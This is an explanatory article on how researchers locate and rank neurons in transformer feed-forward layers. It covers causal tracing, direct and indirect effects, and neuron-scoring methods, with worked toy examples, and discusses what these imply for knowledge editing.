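# Locating task-critical neurons in transformer feed-forward layers, and what this means for knowledge editing

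## What a neuron in a feed-forward layer is

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks many layers of the same form. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which is also called a feed-forward layer (FFN) or multilayer perceptron (MLP). The feed-forward part holds most of the layer's weights, the numbers learned in training, and splits exactly into thousands of small units called neurons. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for the neurons that a particular answer depends on, such as "Canberra" for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", or that a whole task depends on, such as reading the text in an image.

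Methods in the neighbouring field of knowledge editing change a trained model so that it gives a new answer about one chosen fact and its other answers stay the same. Many of these methods change feed-forward weights. Researchers disagree about whether finding the neurons behind a fact shows where to edit, partly because they use the words "neuron" and "located" loosely.

### From text to a prediction

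A transformer processes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the prompt the model looks up a vector, that is, a list of numbers. This vector is the first state of what researchers call the residual stream at that token's position. From there on every attention layer and every feed-forward layer computes a vector of the same length and adds it to the stream. Nothing replaces what was there before, as the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so information accumulates from layer to layer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream r after layer l as a running sum:

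r_l = r_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here a is the output of attention and m the output of the feed-forward layer.

Attention carries information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then adds a weighted sum of vectors from those positions to the residual stream. Without attention, the stream at "is" in "The capital of Australia is" would contain no information about Australia. A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same parameters at every position.

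After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why models make errors with balanced parentheses, describes this step as multiplying the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get the logits, which are then converted into probabilities. Each token has its own unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the stream (the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers). A dot product is large when two long vectors point the same way. So, if we ignore some rescaling that the model does before this step, a component directly raises a token's logit when the vector it adds points along that token's unembedding vector.

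### Two projections and what lies between them

Let x be the residual stream at one token position, after the rescaling that most models apply before each layer, and let d be its length. The feed-forward layer multiplies x by a matrix W_up, which has d rows and d_ff columns, and so projects it up to a longer vector of d_ff numbers. It then applies a nonlinear function f to each of those numbers separately. In early transformers f was ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second matrix, W_down, with d_ff rows and d columns, projects the result back down:

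z = f(x W_up)

m = z W_down = Σ_i z_i W_down[i,:]

The notation W_down[i,:] means row i of the matrix, and W_up[:,i] means column i. The sum on the right is only matrix multiplication written out, but it is what makes talk of neurons possible. It splits the layer's output into d_ff separate vectors, one for each coordinate of z. And each coordinate of z depends on x through a single column of W_up:

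z_i = f(x · W_up[:,i])

Neuron i is coordinate i of the feed-forward layer's hidden vector, together with its input weights (column i of W_up) and its output weights (row i of W_down). Its post-activation value at a given token position is z_i. Researchers say that a neuron reads from the residual stream and writes to it. Reading is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the layer's input, and writing is the addition of its output weights, scaled by z_i, to the residual stream.

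In a toy layer with d = 2 and three neurons, let the input be x = (1, 2) and the columns of W_up be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products of x with these columns are 1, 2 and −1, and applying ReLU gives the neuron values z = (1, 2, 0). If the rows of W_down are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (5, 5), the layer's output is m = 1·(3, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 0·(5, 5) = (3, 2). The third neuron has the largest output weights but adds nothing because its value is zero on this input. It might contribute the most on another input, since the weights stay fixed after training but the neuron's value changes from token to token.

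The definition comes from *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026), which presents HONES, a method for ranking neurons by their contribution to an answer. The paper takes z at the last token of the prompt and calls its i-th element the i-th neuron of the layer. It mistakenly gives the neuron's input weight as W_up[i,i], a single number on the diagonal of the matrix. A neuron needs d input weights, one for each coordinate of x, and by the matrix shapes stated in the paper, these are column i of W_up. (Since d_ff is larger than d, most neurons have no diagonal entry.) *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) correctly puts the input weights in the columns of the first matrix and the output weights in the rows of the second.

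Papers mix up rows and columns often enough that it is worth checking the matrix shapes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) defines the down-projection with d_ff rows, but one formula uses column i where it should use row i. Other papers correctly swap rows and columns because they use a different convention, which doesn't change the neuron itself. For example, *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (Sato and Takagi, 2025) puts the matrix to the left of the vector, so a neuron's input weights are a row of one matrix and its output weights are a column of the other.

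### Gated layers

Most recent open models use a feed-forward layer with a third matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several such designs, and the one that has since spread furthest is SwiGLU. In the notation of *Prox* (2026), which still describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted of the family, the layer computes two projections of x, passes one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the results coordinate by coordinate. For a single neuron:

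z_i = SiLU(x · W_gate[:,i]) × (x · W_up[:,i])

with SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)). The second step, m = z W_down, stays as it was. A neuron in a gated layer therefore has two input vectors and one output vector, and its post-activation value is the product of two readings.

For a fair comparison, Shazeer kept the number of weights constant by reducing the gated layers from 3,072 neurons to 2,048. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error, was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. He offered no explanation and attributed the success of these designs to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU, says the theoretical reasons for this success are still poorly understood.

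A ReLU neuron can only add a multiple of its output weights to the stream or add nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract them, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Suppose the gate reading is 4, so that SiLU gives about 3.93. If the other reading is 2, the neuron's value is about 7.9. If the other reading is −2, the value is about −7.9, and the neuron writes the exact opposite vector. A list of the tokens that a gated neuron's output weights favour is therefore an incomplete description, because in some contexts the neuron lowers the scores of those tokens.

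Gerstner and Schütze also compared what neurons read with what they write in 12 models. They measured the cosine between each neuron's up-projection input vector and its output vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The median was positive in the early layers of every model and negative in the last ones. So early neurons tend to strengthen a direction already in the residual stream, while late neurons tend more to remove one. They also found that many neurons have gate and up vectors that are nearly at right angles but still seem to represent the same concept, as though the neuron tested for it twice.

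### How many there are

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its model family, lists the smallest model as having 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward dimension of 14,336. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists the same figures for Llama-3.1-8B. The model therefore has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has two input vectors and one output vector of 4,096 weights each, or 12,288 weights in total. Together, the neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly eight billion weights. The report's largest model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons each, or about 6.7 million neurons.

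These counts include each neuron once, but a neuron takes a separate value at each token position. On a prompt of 20 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B computes more than nine million values of z_i. Some authors treat the same neuron at two positions as two objects, as Arora and colleagues do when they trace which parts of a model influence which others. A claim that "200 neurons" suffice for some behaviour can therefore mean 200 pairs of neuron and position.

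### Neurons as keys and values

The idea that these units might store something in particular comes mainly from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They observed that the feed-forward equations are almost the same as those of an older design, the neural memory, in which a network compares an input with a set of keys and returns a mixture of the corresponding values. The only difference is that the mixing weights must sum to one in a neural memory but not in a feed-forward layer. On this reading, the input weights of neuron i are a key, which detects a pattern in the text so far, and its output weights are a value, which promotes the tokens likely to come next.

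Geva and colleagues tested whether the keys match patterns a person would recognise, which algebra alone cannot show. They took a 16-layer ReLU model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and drew ten neurons at random from each layer. For each neuron, they computed z_i on every prefix of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then searched each set of 25 for patterns that occurred at least three times. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the prefixes. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as prefixes ending in the word "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, more of them were based on topic, such as television shows.

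The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output embeddings, which serve as the unembedding vectors, to find the token with the highest score. They then checked whether this token matched the word that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In higher layers the agreement rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess from the vocabulary. Random guessing among some 270,000 tokens is a very lenient baseline, since a neuron that always favoured "the" would easily beat it. However, the matches include words as specific as "jail" and "extratropical", which a bias towards common words would not produce.

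The same 2020 experiments also gave evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one neuron. On a typical input, between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer were active. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60 per cent of the time. A neuron's output is also added to everything already in the stream. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), which keeps the key-value interpretation, notes that this makes it hard to trace later behaviour back to individual neurons.

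Geva and colleagues changed input texts but never switched a neuron off. Their results show which text accompanies a neuron's highest values, but not what the neuron does at moderate values or whether the model's answer depends on it.

### Why the coordinates of z are special

Singling out the coordinates of z requires a reason, because a vector of 14,336 numbers can be described using infinitely many sets of axes, and one could instead study the coordinates of m or of the residual stream.

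The answer lies in the function f. Rotating the residual stream leaves the model's output exactly the same for every input, provided that every component writes its vector in rotated form and every component that reads the stream first undoes the rotation. The weights all change, but additions and dot products do not depend on the choice of axes, and neither does the rescaling once its learned factors are moved into the next matrix. Coordinate 7 of m therefore has no meaning of its own.

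The trick fails for z because f acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). If the rotation comes first, the pair becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so rotating the space of z changes what the model computes. One can still renumber the neurons, or in a gated layer flip the signs of a neuron's up-projection and output vectors together, but the set of neurons stays the same. A basis fixed in this way is usually called a privileged basis.

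Arora and colleagues found that this distinction matters in practice when they looked for the smallest set of units in Llama-3.1-8B that accounts for the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were coordinates of z than when they were coordinates of m. Their hypothesis that the privileged basis explains this is reasonable, but it does not imply that each neuron has one meaning. Many neurons seem to have several, so some researchers prefer sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

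The contrast with the residual stream is also imperfect. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that the stream's coordinates, which should be arbitrary in theory, are not quite arbitrary in trained models. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer, the standard training procedure, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### What "located here" can mean

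If a researcher reports that the fact about Canberra is located in a particular set of 50 neurons, that could mean three things, and each needs a different test.

It may mean that the fact can be read out from these neurons, meaning that a simple classifier given only their values of z_i can tell which answer is correct. But a great deal can be read out from almost anywhere. Ye and colleagues trained such classifiers for general properties of text, such as sentiment, on neurons from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers scored 0.876, compared with 0.837 on an untrained transformer with random weights. Successful read-out shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

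The claim may instead be that intervening on the neurons changes the answer. In the toy layer above, setting the second neuron's value to zero changes m from (3, 2) to (3, 0). One can do the same to 50 neurons in a real model and check whether it still answers "Canberra". If it doesn't, that is evidence that the model uses those neurons to produce the answer. But the answer would also disappear if the neurons were needed to name any capital or to produce grammatical English, so the test needs other prompts for comparison.

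Or the claim may be that editing these weights changes the fact. Rewriting the output weights of the 50 neurons changes what they add to the residual stream on every later prompt, even those unrelated to Australia. The edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer under different wordings and its unrelated answers stay the same. Success does not show that the old answer came from those neurons, because a new vector can be large enough to outweigh "Canberra" even when it is written into neurons that had no part in producing that answer.

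## Why the activation at the last token is measured

A neuron has a separate activation at each token position, so researchers must choose a position before they can rank neurons. Many methods use the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues do so in their HONES method because the activation there "directly affects next-token prediction". That is correct, but neurons can also affect the prediction indirectly, and when a model recalls a fact, much of the computation happens at earlier tokens in the prompt.

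### Direct and indirect effects

The model computes the next-token logits from the residual stream at the last position only. In "The capital of Australia is", a neuron that fires at "is" adds its output directly to that stream. If it fires at "Australia" instead, it can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries some of its output to "is". No attention follows the last feed-forward layer, so a neuron in that layer has no effect on the answer when it fires at "Australia".

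A component's direct effect on a logit is what its output adds to that logit through the final residual stream. Its indirect effect is how much it changes the logit by changing the outputs of later components. A neuron at the last token can have both effects, while a neuron at an earlier position has only indirect effects.

A toy model with one feed-forward layer and two vocabulary tokens shows how to calculate direct effects. The residual stream at the last token is x = (2, 1). The columns of W_up are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the nonlinearity is ReLU, and the rows of W_down are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (5, 0). The unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome".

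The dot products of x with the three columns are 2, 1 and −1, so z = (2, 1, 0). The layer adds m = 2·(2, 0) + 1·(0, 3) + 0·(5, 0) = (4, 3), and the final stream is x + m = (6, 4). The logits are therefore 6 for "Paris" and 4 for "Rome". The logit margin is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen alternative, so if "Paris" is correct, its margin over "Rome" is 2.

Everything after z is addition and multiplication by fixed weights, so the margin splits exactly into one share for each neuron and one for x. A neuron's share is its direct contribution to the margin:

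z_i W_down[i,:] · (u_Paris − u_Rome)

Here u stands for an unembedding vector, and the difference between the two is (1, −1).

| Source | Vector it adds to the final stream | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (4, 0) | +4 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 3) | −3 |
| Neuron 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x itself | (2, 1) | +1 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves a stream of (2, 4) and a margin of −2, so the model answers "Rome". The margin falls by exactly the neuron's contribution. Neuron 3 has zero activation, so it contributes nothing despite its large output weights. The choice of alternative answer matters for neuron 2. This neuron adds nothing to the logit of "Paris", so it would appear irrelevant in a ranking by that logit alone, yet removing it would raise the margin from 2 to 5.

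### What normalisation and later layers change

Real models rescale the final stream before they compute the logits. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a study of how to repair code-writing models, describes how the final normalisation divides the stream by its root mean square, S, and multiplies it by a learned gain. We can absorb the gain into the unembedding vectors, which leaves only the division. For the stream (6, 4), S is about 5.1, so the margin shrinks from 2 to 0.39. Every contribution shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the neurons on this prompt stays the same.

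Ablation changes S as well. Without neuron 1 the stream is (2, 4) and S is about 3.2. The logit of "Paris" falls from 1.18 to 0.63, which is less than the neuron's rescaled contribution of 0.78. The logit of "Rome" rises from 0.78 to 1.26, although no component writes anything more in that direction. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the general formula for a component with no later layers after it:

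Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

S′ is the scale after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect. When the ablation shrinks the stream, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term amplifies the logit that the other components have built up.

Rushing and Nanda studied normalisation as one cause of self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a removed component. In their example, an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair amounts to 0.3. They estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair. They also found that the amount of self-repair varies widely between tokens, and that for some heads the direct effect hardly predicts the effect of ablation.

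Later layers cause much of the rest. Suppose the toy model has a further layer with one neuron, with input weights (1, 0) and output weights (−0.25, 0), and no normalisation. On the stream (6, 4), this later neuron takes the value 6 and adds (−1.5, 0), which reduces the margin to 0.5. Without neuron 1, the later neuron receives (2, 4), takes the value 2 and adds only (−0.5, 0), which gives a margin of −2.5. Ablating neuron 1 therefore lowers the margin by 3 rather than 4. The direct effect of neuron 1 is still +4, and its indirect effect, through the later neuron, is −1.

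Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent compensation generally occurs because the later neuron opposes the signal all along, and ablation only removes what it was opposing. They had four instruction-tuned models judge statements as true or false and varied the signal of one or two core neurons in steps. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the size of the change, and 52 of these opposed the core. The components were selected because their weights favour or suppress words for truth or falsity, so the share that oppose the core may be quite different among all neurons. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30 per cent may be higher because they removed whole attention heads on general text.

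This kind of opposition is common near the output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the most likely token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found the same effect when models choose between two software tools. The last feed-forward layer reduced the winning tool's lead in 27 of 32 runs on Gemma 3 4B and in 30 of 32 on Qwen 3 4B. A last-layer neuron's large negative contribution to the right answer is therefore not evidence of a fault.

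The direct contribution, divided by S, is exactly what a neuron adds to the logit on a given run. It predicts the effect of ablating the neuron less accurately the more layers lie between the neuron and the output.

### Causal tracing

Measuring activation only at the last token misses any neuron that contributed at an earlier position. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to find which positions and layers matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle".

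1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher stores every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of the embeddings, and the model mostly loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, the subject is just as noisy, but at one position and one layer the researcher puts back the state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that as usual.

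The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Unlike above, "indirect" here refers to the part of the subject's influence that passes through the restored state, by whatever path it then reaches the output. A state at the last token can therefore have a large indirect effect even if it acts on the logits directly.

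Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, predicts correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.47 per cent, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. Restoring a single state had a strong effect in two places, which they call the late site and the early site. The late site is the last token of the prompt in the final layers. A strong effect there is unsurprising, since restoring the very last state restores the whole prediction. The early site is the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring its state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

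They then restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. They restored ten consecutive layers at a time because restoring any single layer's output had a negligible effect. At the last subject token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and restoring it around layer 32 brought the probability back to 16.5 per cent. Ten feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL contain 64,000 neurons, so causal tracing is far too coarse to pick out neurons within the region it identifies.

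Meng and colleagues also tested whether the feed-forward layers at the early site compute something or merely pass it on. They restored a state at the last subject token but held the feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. The feed-forward layers in between must therefore turn information about the subject's identity into something the model needs for the answer.

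The early site is an average across facts, and individual facts can differ from it. The decisive token is "Windows" for the maker of "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric". Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that the results also vary between models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the early feed-forward site, but in Qwen-based models, restoring the outputs of early attention layers had unusually large effects.

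Their tests gave partly conflicting results, though. When Choe and colleagues held the most influential layers of Qwen-2.5-1.5B at their corrupted values, the average effect fell by 84 per cent for feed-forward layers but only 8 per cent for attention layers. They think this test understates the role of attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer, and they give more weight to a test that switches off the outputs entirely. In that test, early attention again mattered in the Qwen-based models. The results are compatible if feed-forward layers are important at the subject in all these models and early attention contributes more in some of them.

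### How a fact reaches the last token

Causal tracing shows where restoring a state helps, but not how information moves from the early site to the late one. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this movement in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete correctly with "Apple".

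The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over several consecutive layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject.

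Geva and colleagues next looked at what the state at the last subject token contains before the transfer. They multiplied it by the output embeddings, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of such related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this position reduced the share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject before the model selects one, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment.

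Attention layers usually select the answer. In 68.2 per cent of the queries on GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer wrote a vector at the last token whose top-scoring token was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state at that point, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token. Some of the knowledge also seems to be stored in the attention weights, since a head's weights alone linked a subject token to the answer in 30.2 per cent of the cases where attention extracted it.

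On this account, many of the feed-forward neurons that raise the score of "Apple" at the last token do so only after attention has moved "Apple" there. They would rank highly even if other neurons, at "Music", had retrieved the fact. But the figure of 31.3 per cent probably understates what feed-forward layers do at the last token. It counts a layer only if the answer is its top-scoring token, so it can miss a layer whose neurons each raise the answer's score a little.

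Later work supports the view that several mechanisms contribute to factual recall. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their contributions as additive. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined facts whose answer depends on a stated year and found two parallel routes in four open models. One runs through the last subject token. In the other, the last position attends directly to the year, and feed-forward layers there use the year to favour the answer that fits it. Most queries use both routes, so feed-forward neurons at the last token can help choose the answer as well as amplify it.

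The changeover also happens at a fairly definite depth. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on finding the month that comes a given number of months after another. Shifting the state at the starting month towards that of a different month changed the answer when done in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifting the state at the last token changed it in the last third. A ranking based on last-token activations will therefore tend to favour neurons in late layers.

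### Value neurons and query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, work backwards from the neurons found at the last token to the neurons that helped activate them. They call the first kind value neurons and the second kind query neurons. A value neuron directly raises the probability of the answer when its output enters the residual stream at the last token, so they find value neurons by measuring how much each one increases the answer's log probability. A query neuron helps activate value neurons, and its own output weights need not point towards the answer.

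We can find query neurons by applying the same arithmetic one step earlier. The stream is the sum of what earlier components add to it, so the dot product of the stream and a value neuron's input weights splits into one share per component. In the toy model, neuron 1 has input weights (1, 0) and takes the value 2 on x = (2, 1). If an attention head had added (1.5, 0) to the stream and the rest of the network had added (0.5, 1), the head would account for 1.5 of that 2. Yu and Ananiadou rank components by these shares and ignore the nonlinearity, on the grounds that it rarely changes the order.

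Yu and Ananiadou applied the method to GPT-2 large and Llama-7B, with answers that were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. The feed-forward value neurons were in deep layers and were activated mainly by attention in middle and deep layers. They also split each attention head into neurons, each with its own input and output weights. The most important attention neurons received their input mostly from feed-forward neurons in shallow and middle layers. They scored these feed-forward neurons at every token position. The result fits the path from the early site to the late one, but traces it through individual neurons rather than whole layers.

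Ablation confirms that both kinds of neuron matter. Removing the top 200 attention neurons and the top 100 feed-forward neurons for each sentence cut the probability of the right answer by more than 99 per cent in both models. Removing the top 1,000 query neurons in the shallow layers cut it by 95 per cent. Removing the same numbers of random neurons changed it by at most 0.22 and 1.1 per cent, respectively. Random neurons are a weak comparison, however, because most have little influence on any given prompt. Removing 1,000 influential neurons from the shallow layers might also damage many other answers.

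Yu and Ananiadou listed the tokens that each neuron's output weights favour and found that most value neurons favoured tokens related to the answer, but only a few query neurons did. A method that looks for neurons whose output weights favour "Canberra" at the last token will therefore miss most of the query neurons, even though the answer depends on them.

### Answers of several tokens

A model may split "Washington" into "Wash" and "ington". It predicts "Wash" from the end of the prompt and appends it to the text. "Wash" is then the last token, and the model predicts "ington" from that position, where each neuron has a new activation.

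Geva and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the first token of the answer. This is accurate for that token but cannot distinguish answers that start with the same one. *Mind the Gaps* measures each quantity for an answer token at the position that predicts that token, so the activation and the token always match. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, multiply the activation at the last token by the weights linking the neuron to each answer token in turn, then pool the top neurons for all the tokens. They leave out the final layers because changing these when editing a fact can damage the model's general language ability.

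Wang and colleagues combine the whole answer into one vector. For short answers they average the unembedding vectors of its tokens, and for image captions they give rarer words more weight. They then multiply this vector by what each neuron writes at the end of the prompt. The resulting scores can be compared across tasks as different as captioning and reading text, but they treat all the answer's tokens as if the model predicted them at the same position. A neuron that writes "ington" only after "Wash" has appeared may be inactive at the end of the prompt and score zero. A neuron that promotes "ington" too early gets a higher score, although "ington" competes with "Wash" at that position. The activation at the end of the prompt therefore reveals less about how the model produces longer answers.

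### When to measure at other positions

To find the neurons that retrieve a fact about a subject, it is usually better to measure at the last subject token. The editing method ROME, also by Meng and colleagues, takes its activations there. An earlier subject token can matter more, as "Windows" can matter more than "Player", so it is worth running a causal trace on the facts in question before choosing a token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* found early effects on the choice of a software tool at the words of the user's request, and later effects in attention at the last token.

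With images, the right position to measure depends on the model. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) tested factual questions about entities shown in pictures. In LLaVA models, which build on an existing language model, only the late site at the last token was active. The underlying language models had both sites when the name appeared as text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B also had both sites for images. Wang and colleagues use the same last-token score for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If their tasks resemble these factual questions, the score misses more of the relevant computation in Qwen than in LLaVA.

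The last token has no special role in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions instead of adding one token at a time at the end. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to 194 examples in such a model. Restoring states at the subject had the larger effect up to about layer 24, and the larger effect shifted to the masked position between layers 25 and 28. The activation at the masked position is therefore the counterpart of the last-token activation in these models.

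## How to rank neurons by their contribution to an answer

Researchers rank neurons by a score that estimates how much the answer depends on each one. Measuring this directly would mean switching off one neuron at a time and rerunning the model. Llama-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, so a single prompt would need 352,256 extra runs. The usual scores therefore rely on methods that need less computation. Those that need the least use only a forward pass, which is one ordinary run from prompt to prediction. Others also need backward passes, which start from the output and compute a gradient for every neuron at once. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output would change if the neuron's value changed slightly.

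### How strongly and how often a neuron fires

The simplest scores use activations alone. Wang and colleagues take three of them as baselines for HONES. For each prompt x they record the neuron's highest value at any token position, a_i(x), rather than its value at the last token. Over N prompts they then compute:

mean activation: μ_i = (1/N) Σ_x |a_i(x)|

activation probability: p_i = (number of prompts with a_i(x) > 0) / N

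activation entropy: H_i = −p_i log p_i − (1 − p_i) log(1 − p_i)

None of these formulas includes the answer, so they are easy to apply to any task, including image captioning, where many different answers are acceptable. For the same reason, they can't distinguish neurons that make the answer more likely from neurons that make it less likely. In the toy layer of the previous section, the three neurons take the values 2, 1 and 0, and the correct answer is "Paris". Ranking by activation size puts neuron 2 second, although it pushes the output only towards "Rome" and the model would do better without it.

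Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, found the same weakness when they looked for neurons that express single facts, such as the capital of Ireland, in BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences. When they chose about four neurons per fact by activation size and set them to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by only 1.47 per cent on average. When they chose neurons by their own gradient-based score, it fell by 29.03 per cent. The neurons with high activation had little to do with particular facts. Their average activation was 2.47 on prompts that expressed the fact and 2.24 on random text, and two facts about different relations had nearly two of the four neurons in common.

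Another problem with entropy is that it is highest when a neuron fires on half the prompts and zero when it fires on all of them, so a neuron that fires on every text-reading prompt gets the lowest possible score. Taking the maximum over positions also makes activation probability less useful for ranking. A prompt with an image can contain hundreds of tokens, and the neuron counts as active if its value is positive at just one of them. Many neurons therefore probably have a probability close to 1, which makes them hard to tell apart.

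### Direct contribution and the rise in log probability

Unlike the activation statistics, the direct contribution depends on the answer, through its unembedding vector u:

c_i = z_i W_down[i,:] · u

After the forward pass, scoring all the neurons in a layer takes only one matrix multiplication, so the method adds very little compute. The score leaves out indirect effects. It can also overstate the contribution of a neuron that raises many logits together if u belongs to a single token.

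Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds (3, 1, 1, 1) to these logits raises the probability of the first token from 3 to 20 per cent. A neuron that adds (6, 4, 4, 4) has the same effect, because the extra 3 on every logit leaves the differences between them, and so the probabilities, unchanged. Yet its direct contribution to the first token's logit is twice as large, at 6 rather than 3. Ranking neurons by their effect on the logit margin removes this error, because a shift shared by all logits cancels.

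Yu and Ananiadou's own score is the rise in the answer's log probability when the neuron's output enters the residual stream:

Imp_i = log p(answer | r + z_i W_down[i,:]) − log p(answer | r)

Here r is the stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and p(answer | r) is the answer's probability if r were the final stream. Computing the score doesn't require a backward pass, but it takes more compute than the direct contribution because the logits of the whole vocabulary must be calculated for each neuron.

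In the toy layer, r is (2, 1), which gives "Paris" a probability of 0.73. Adding neuron 1's output raises this probability to 0.99, and adding neuron 2's output instead lowers it to 0.12. For this example, the table compares the scores that take little compute.

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Length of output weights | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Activation × length of output weights | 4 | 3 | 0 |
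| Direct contribution to the "Paris" logit | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct contribution to the margin over "Rome" | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| Rise in log probability of "Paris" | 0.31 | −1.81 | 0 |

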